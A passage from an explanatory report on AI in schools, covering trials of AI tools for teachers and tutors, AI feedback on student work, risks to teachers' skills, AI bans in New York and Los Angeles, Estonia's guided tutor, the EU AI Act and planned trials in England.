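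In the Turkish trial, motivation fell more among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. This result is harder to explain, because a new AI tool should have changed these teachers' lessons less than their colleagues', unless the heavy users also used the new tool much more. During the trial, they also became more pessimistic about whether AI helps students learn, while teachers who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that teachers are impressed at first and notice the drawbacks later.

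Teachers without the tool could still use ChatGPT or any other AI, so the trial compares the tool with whatever teachers would have used anyway. Sungu thinks this may have made the harm look smaller than it is.

### Live advice for tutors

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a much narrower tool, an AI adviser for tutors. They worked with FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors teach maths by text chat, and randomly gave about half of 783 tutors access to the adviser for seven weeks. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 in a southern school district, and all had been behind in maths.

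Suppose a pupil says that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7. A tutor who isn't sure how to respond can click a button, and the program sends the recent messages, with names removed, to a language model. The program then shows the tutor three possible replies, such as a question about how the pupil got 2/7. The tutor can edit a reply, request new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore the suggestions. The researchers based these strategies on earlier work in which experienced teachers explained their reasoning aloud.

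Pupils had to pass a short quiz before they could start the next topic. They passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. The gains were larger among tutors whom the company had rated poorly or who had less experience:

| Tutors | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

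Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Access alone raised it by 4, so tutors must have used the tool in only about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. In interviews, some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils' age, so they had to simplify them.

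The quiz came in the same session, so it doesn't measure how much pupils remembered later. The researchers had planned to use the end-of-year maths test as their main measure, and they found no significant improvement on it. But the company matched pupils with whichever tutor was available, so most pupils had some sessions with the tool and some without, and the test was very unlikely to detect a difference. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny, though the tool costs only about $20 per tutor a year.

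### Comments on students' work

Walker and colleagues describe several trials of AI feedback, including two in which AI assisted the person marking. In a trial by Lu and colleagues (2026), teaching assistants marked essays by 354 American economics students. The teaching assistants who saw AI suggestions, which they could use, edit or discard, gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and the feedback was better. Their students improved their essays more in revision but did not do significantly better on a later test. Mahinpei and colleagues (2026) found that AI drafts made teaching assistants more likely to comment on students' work and made their comments longer. Students found the comments about as useful as those written without AI. Only 11 teaching assistants took part in each trial, so a few unusually careful or careless ones could have affected the results.

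In other trials, AI wrote the feedback itself. Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 391 German students comments on their English essays from either GPT-4 or their teachers, and found no significant difference in how well students revised the essays or wrote afterwards. Students who got immediate comments from the AI found them more useful and motivating, but did not spend longer revising. In an American trial with 197 college students, Zhao and colleagues (2026) (a different team from the one that audited AI tutors) found that feedback from GPT-5 and from a human educator led to equivalent learning gains. Students rated the AI's feedback as clearer and trusted both about equally.

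AI feedback therefore beat human feedback on speed, quantity and students' opinions of it, but not on how well students performed later. It could still help a teacher with 120 essays to mark, who might otherwise return them three weeks late or without comments.

AI can also help teachers follow students' progress. In a study of 874 American teachers, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave some of them AI summaries of how their classes were doing on assignments, including which students were struggling and what to review. These teachers' students started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not improve.

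### Why weaker tutors gained and weaker teachers lost

Tutor CoPilot and the Turkish tool differ most obviously in how much they produce at once. A tutor can read three short replies in a few seconds, and a bad choice affects only one message. A teacher who asks for a week of lessons has to check whether the examples are in a sensible order, whether they suit what the class already knows, and which mistakes they might encourage. Weak teachers lack the knowledge these checks require. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* argues that teachers therefore need more professional knowledge when they use AI, and that schools should plan for the typical teacher, not the expert.

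Checking also takes time, which reduces the benefit of using AI. Sungu, who uses AI to make games and polls for university classes, says improving the output takes as much time as the AI saves. Teachers have more to check when each pupil gets different material. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) describes seven middle school teachers who used GPT-4o to write maths problems about their students' interests. A teacher who gave each of 30 pupils five such problems would have 150 to check.

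When skilled people do check the AI's work, the results are better. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the British trial in which experienced tutors checked every message, pupils did at least as well with LearnLM as with human tutors. But those messages were short, like the suggestions in Tutor CoPilot, so the trial doesn't show whether the tutors' skill or the size of the task mattered more.

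The two tools also replaced different things. Before Tutor CoPilot, many of the company's tutors sent scripted messages such as "Please try again", which are easy to improve on. The Turkish teachers replaced lessons they had prepared for their own classes, in schools where exam results were already high. Their students also knew them, whereas the American pupils often got a new tutor and so were less likely to miss a tutor's personal style.

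The results may also conflict less than they seem. Neither trial found a significant average effect on a major exam, and Tutor CoPilot's gains were on a quiz taken minutes after the help. Walker and colleagues note that the studies don't isolate which of their differences matters.

A trial in Bogotá, Colombia, suggests that broad lesson-planning tools can work. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) studied an AI platform for maths teachers in poor areas. Before the platform plans a lesson, the teacher has to describe the class, choose 10 to 15 factors that affect her students' learning, such as disability or recent migration, and select strategies for each. Teachers also got a training day, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars, compared with one hour of training in Turkey. After about three months, students in schools with the platform scored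 about 0.2 SD higher in maths.

This result is preliminary. The researchers did not choose the 29 schools at random, and some schools switched groups after the random assignment. The training might also have raised scores without the AI. But if the final tests also show the gain, the Turkish losses probably came from how teachers used the tool, not simply from letting AI help with whole lessons.

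### Could teachers lose their own skills?

The OECD lists the loss of professional skills among the risks of teachers' AI use, as does EdTech Hub's *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers Roles in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026). RTÉ's *Warning over uncritical AI use in education* quotes the OECD's fear that overreliance on AI will turn teachers into "supervisors".

Kirschner's reason is that teachers become experts by planning lessons. A teacher who writes her own questions on negative numbers has to think about why a pupil might believe that −5 is greater than −3, so she is better prepared when one says it. If AI writes the questions, she may never think about it. De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, reports that Sungu and colleagues explain their results in a similar way.

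The argument is plausible, and the finding that programmers learned less about a new tool when AI wrote their code gives it some indirect support. But the Turkish trial measured how students did while their teachers had the AI, so it is not evidence that the teachers lost skills. Poor materials could have caused the students' losses even if the teachers were as skilled as ever. To test whether teachers lose skills, researchers would have to take the tool away after a year or so and compare these teachers' lessons with those of colleagues who never had it. None of the trials above did this.

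Teachers mostly report the opposite. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 69% of teachers said AI had improved their teaching methods or skills, according to Education Week (2025). This is weak evidence, because teachers may mistake having better worksheets for teaching better, just as students may mistake having a correct solution for understanding it.

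Some AI tools are designed to build teachers' skills instead of doing their work. TeachFX analyses lessons and gives teachers feedback on how they question students. Demszky and colleagues (2025) tested it in a five-month trial with 369 American maths and science teachers. The feedback led teachers to ask 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, but had no clear effect on how much students talked or how well they reasoned. Demszky and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of this approach with 414 online instructors. It led the instructors to build on students' ideas 10% more often and to talk 5% less.

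Tutor CoPilot might also teach the tutors, since they repeatedly see good replies to real mistakes. If they remember these replies, they may teach better even in sessions where they don't use the tool. In that case, the 14-point estimate is too high, because it attributes the whole improvement to the sessions where they used it. Wang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether tutors keep these skills.

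The risk is probably greatest for new teachers, because a trainee who starts with AI might never learn to plan a lesson, while an experienced teacher may only lose a little skill. But trainees also have the most to gain from good advice. *Scalable Mentoring for Teachers* (Del Toro, 2026) describes a registered trial that gives teachers an AI mentor for a school year and will measure how they teach and whether they stay in the job.

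## What can schools and governments do about these risks?

Schools can keep AI away from younger pupils, test students without it, teach them to use it well, or supply tools that guide students instead of giving them answers. Governments can also regulate software that judges students. Supervised tests have the best evidence because they show what students can do alone, but they don't stop students from copying their homework. Nobody has yet measured whether banning AI in schools improves learning.

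### Bans in New York and Los Angeles, Gemini in Miami

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI. New York City banned generative AI tools for pupils up to grade 8 (about age 14). According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the ban lasts one school year and covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total.

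The detailed rules are in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. No school may use software with generative AI for pupils in these grades. High schools may apply to pilot five approved tools, and each student can take part in only one pilot. One of the tools, Edia, coaches students through maths problems for 20 minutes a week, in class and not for homework. Disabled pupils keep the assistive technology in their individual plans, and pupils learning English keep the tools they need. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to mark work, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a grade.

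The ban also applies to AI inside other products. Officials said they would switch off the AI in more than 38 programs, including the reading tutor Amira, or remove any program whose AI could not be switched off (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on its laptops and tablets for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Before that, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship.

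Miami-Dade County in Florida, the third-largest US school district, blocked chatbots in 2023 but has since introduced one. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) describes how staff spent months testing nearly a dozen tools, partly by trying to provoke offensive replies. They chose Google's Gemini and began giving it to more than 105,000 high school students. The district's youngest pupils have no access to open AI programs, according to Axios' *AI "is here." Miami-Dade Public Schools wants to create guidelines*, so its policy differs from New York's mainly for teenagers.

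Norway's limits on AI in schools depend on pupils' age. eWeek's *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools* reports that pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI, those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and schools should teach 17- to 19-year-olds to use it appropriately.

### The case for and against a ban

Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The long Khanmigo trial in Tennessee found small gains, which gives his view some support. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argued that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again, and the experiments on skipped practice support this.

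But those experiments, and the Chinese exam results, mostly involve people using a general-purpose chatbot to get answers. New York's ban mainly removes software that schools had chosen and teachers could supervise, while the riskiest use happens at home. When a reporter asked about this, Samuels said the city would help teachers deal with AI use at home and that talking to parents was important. In Los Angeles, Dale found no policy or mechanism to stop students from doing schoolwork with AI on their own devices, though the filter still works if they sign in with a district account.

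A ban could affect homework if it persuades parents to set their own rules. It could also give teachers fewer chances to show pupils how to use a chatbot without copying from it.

It isn't clear that younger pupils are at greater risk, either. They lost more marks than older pupils in the Chinese county, but on the American maths platform ALEKS, time spent on word problems fell more among older students.

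Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, quotes an objection from Jean-Claude Brizard, head of Digital Promise, a non-profit that works on technology and equity. He argues that if schools restrict AI, better-off children will learn to use it anyway and poor children will suffer. Poorer American teenagers already do more of their schoolwork with chatbots than richer ones, so they may not lack access. His argument is stronger if it is about guidance, which some children can get from their parents but others only at school.

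Some campaigners think New York's policy is too weak. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a coalition of parents, teachers and students had asked for a complete two-year moratorium. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group, told Klein that high school students in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech".

A complete ban may also be technically impossible. Google's search page now shows AI-written summaries by default, so a pupil looking up volcanoes may read one without asking. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries. In Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says districts that "ban" AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve problems.

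Miami-Dade argues for supplying Gemini on the grounds that students will need AI at work and already use it at home. "There's no way of banning this," said Roberto Alonso, a member of its school board. The district also argues for it on grounds of fairness. In February 2026, it announced free practice through Gemini for the SAT, the college entrance test, with feedback that families often had to pay tutors for (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026). Neither argument is evidence that students learn more. Many students may not use what a district supplies. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* cites two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform they had been given.

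New York will find it hard to tell whether its ban worked, because the ban applies to every pupil up to grade 8 at once. If the city had started with a random half of its schools, it could have compared them with the other half. Now it can only compare its test scores with those of similar districts. Its earlier ban on ChatGPT, in January 2023, was too short to provide much evidence, because the chancellor at the time had dropped it by May.

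### Testing what students can do alone

If homework marks no longer show what students know, schools can base more of the grade on supervised work. The head of the UK's qualifications regulator has warned about cheating with AI, especially in coursework, The Star reports. According to a 2026 MIT report, the university will have to redesign its assessment because AI can complete most undergraduate tasks. The University of Sydney has begun dividing its assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, in which students may use AI.

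Giving homework less weight can change who gets the better grade. Suppose one student copies her homework and gets 95 for it but 50 in the exam, while another does his own and gets 70 for it and 65 in the exam. If homework counts for 40% of the final grade, she finishes with 68 and he finishes with 67. If it counts for 10%, she gets 54.5 and he gets 65.5.

This makes grades more accurate, but it may not make students do the work. In the Chinese county, the final exam alone decides who goes to college, yet most pupils used chatbots and their exam marks fell. Students may also skip homework that hardly counts toward their grade. A short weekly quiz on the homework, taken without AI, would reveal problems months before the exam, and recalling the material would help students remember it.

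Supervised exams limit AI use. On the learning platform ALEKS, students became suspiciously fast at word problems only when nobody was watching. Supervision also means that schools don't have to rely on AI detectors, which falsely accuse some honest students. However, exams only measure what students can remember and work out alone in a fixed time, so they can't test whether someone can research a question for three weeks or improve a draft.

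Exams also disadvantage some students more than others. A student who panics may write down far less than she knows. One with dyslexia may need extra time, and one who can't hold a pen may need a computer that the school has to lock down. Students who work evenings or look after a parent can choose when to do coursework, but they can't reschedule an exam.

Oral questioning tests whether a student can explain and defend her work. A teacher might point to the third line of a student's solution and ask why she divided by two, or what would change if the number were negative. Unlike an exam, oral questioning can check a long project done at home. But ten minutes for each of 30 students takes five hours, and a teacher with five such classes would need 25. Questioning five random students from each class after an assignment would take 50 minutes per class and give each student a one-in-six chance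 of being questioned. That might discourage copying, but none of the trials above tested it.

Oral exams are harder for students who are anxious, stammer, are deaf or are still learning the language. Examiners also know who is speaking, whereas written exams can be marked anonymously. A school can reduce these problems by asking everyone comparable questions and letting some students reply in writing under supervision, but this takes yet more staff time.

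### Lessons about AI and modes that guide

This year, all high school students in New York must take two 45-minute modules on how AI works, its biases, data privacy and appropriate use in school. Those in the pilots or career programmes take a longer course. The aim is to stop students from relying on AI too much or believing its mistakes.

Some evidence links such teaching to better results. Among 15-year-olds who used AI daily, those who regularly had to assess AI-generated information in lessons scored 13 points higher in PISA science, according to The Star. But the gap may only reflect which schools give such lessons. Short written advice has made little difference in experiments, so 90 minutes a year is unlikely to change many habits.

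AI literacy practice may work better with a subject the class already knows. A social studies teacher in Miami had her students read about John F. Kennedy, then ask Gemini to answer as Kennedy and compare its replies with his real speeches. The students found the imitation awkward but credible. They could judge it only because they had studied the speeches first, which is a reason to teach AI literacy within ordinary subjects.

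Schools can also require a mode that guides students, such as ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning or a guided version of Microsoft's Copilot. Students can switch off ChatGPT's study mode, but the accounts in the Sierra Leone trial kept pupils in Guided Learning. School accounts can add other limits. When an official in Miami demonstrated one by asking Gemini for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, Gemini offered to help structure the essay instead.

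None of this stops a pupil from signing out and using her own account. Schools should also ask for evidence about a product's AI features specifically. Accelerate cites EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, as finding that evidence for an established product rarely applies to AI features added later.

### Estonia's guided tutor for a whole country

Estonia has taken the opposite approach to New York. Its AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students free access to an AI tool and trains their teachers to use it. Apolitical's *AI Leap* says that 64% to 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so officials did not think a ban was realistic. They also feared that students with weak study skills would fall further behind without guidance.

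Estonian teachers got access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, and students got their own tool five months later. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the student tool on ChatGPT, but it asks questions before it helps. A student who requests an essay about Greek gods must first explain what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Estonian psychologists wrote 19 criteria for judging the tool's behaviour, such as whether it prompts students to find their own mistakes. It replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, so the project also tests whether AI can tutor in a language with few speakers.

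The first year covered about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, on a budget of €4 million, or about €160 a person. Eurydice reports that the programme now covers vocational schools too. Like New York, it has held off on including young children. According to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, the programme's chief operations officer said it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools.

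The main difficulty is that students can still use ordinary ChatGPT. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts. Just under half of those used the tool each week, or less than a fifth of all the students who could use it. That was only two months after the launch, and the programme doesn't aim to maximise use. In an earlier pilot at ten schools, students said they enjoyed and trusted the guiding version more, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit. But students who say this in a pilot may still choose ordinary ChatGPT when they have an essay due.

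The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a large randomised trial of whether the tool improves learning. It combines standardised tests with students' chat records and measures of their motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected results by the end of 2026.

### Laws on AI that judges students

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is stricter about AI that judges students than about AI that helps them study. It classifies four uses in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests. Developers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, document how the systems work and make it possible for people to oversee them. Schools and universities that use the systems will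 have to assign trained people to oversee them.

These duties are meant to prevent unfair treatment, such as an AI essay marker giving lower scores to speakers of some languages. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law already apply, but until then a university doesn't have to meet the Act's extra requirements before letting AI mark its exams.

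The Act has banned most emotion recognition in schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. For instance, a school may not use cameras to infer from pupils' faces whether they are bored or anxious. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't apply to an AI tutor that infers from a pupil's typed words that she is frustrated.

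The Act will do much less to prevent lost learning, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose. Exam-marking software is high-risk, and a tutor that grades answers to decide what a pupil studies next may be too. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because a student uses it to write her homework.

Some American rules ban uses of AI in schools that the EU will only regulate. Klein reports that Utah passed a law in 2026 that bans schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students' learning. A ban is simpler to enforce than a duty to test for bias, but it rules out good AI graders along with bad ones, and the teachers who grade instead have biases too.

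### Three trials in England

Better evidence would help with most of these decisions. In November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds education research in England, invited secondary schools to join three randomised trials in spring and summer 2027. Ten days earlier, a British minister had said that chatbots had no place in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026).

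The first trial will test whether guided AI improves maths homework. Some Year 9 pupils, aged 13 and 14, will use Gemini's Guided Learning for six weeks while others get their usual homework support, and then all will take a test in class. Up to 51 schools can take part. Pupils can open another chatbot at home, which they couldn't do in most earlier trials of guided tutors, so the result should be closer to what a school could expect. But if the researchers find no effect, they will not be able to tell whether the tutor failed or pupils ignored it without records of which tools pupils used.

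The second will test whether guided AI helps pupils revise for their GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at 16. Year 10 pupils in up to 63 schools will revise with a guided mode of Copilot or Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI. They will take a test without AI one or two weeks later. The design is similar to that of the Turkish experiment, but the delay before the test is longer, so it can show whether a guided mode makes a difference that lasts beyond a lesson.

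The third compares Year 9 biology learning with and without AI in up to 20 schools, and tests pupils' recall about three weeks later. It also examines whether pupils can judge when to hand a task over to AI. If they can't, advising them to use AI sensibly won't be enough.

All three trials will pay particular attention to pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. None of them tests a ban or follows pupils for years. They will also come too late for New York, where the panel of teachers, parents, students and experts has to recommend the city's next policy in April 2027.
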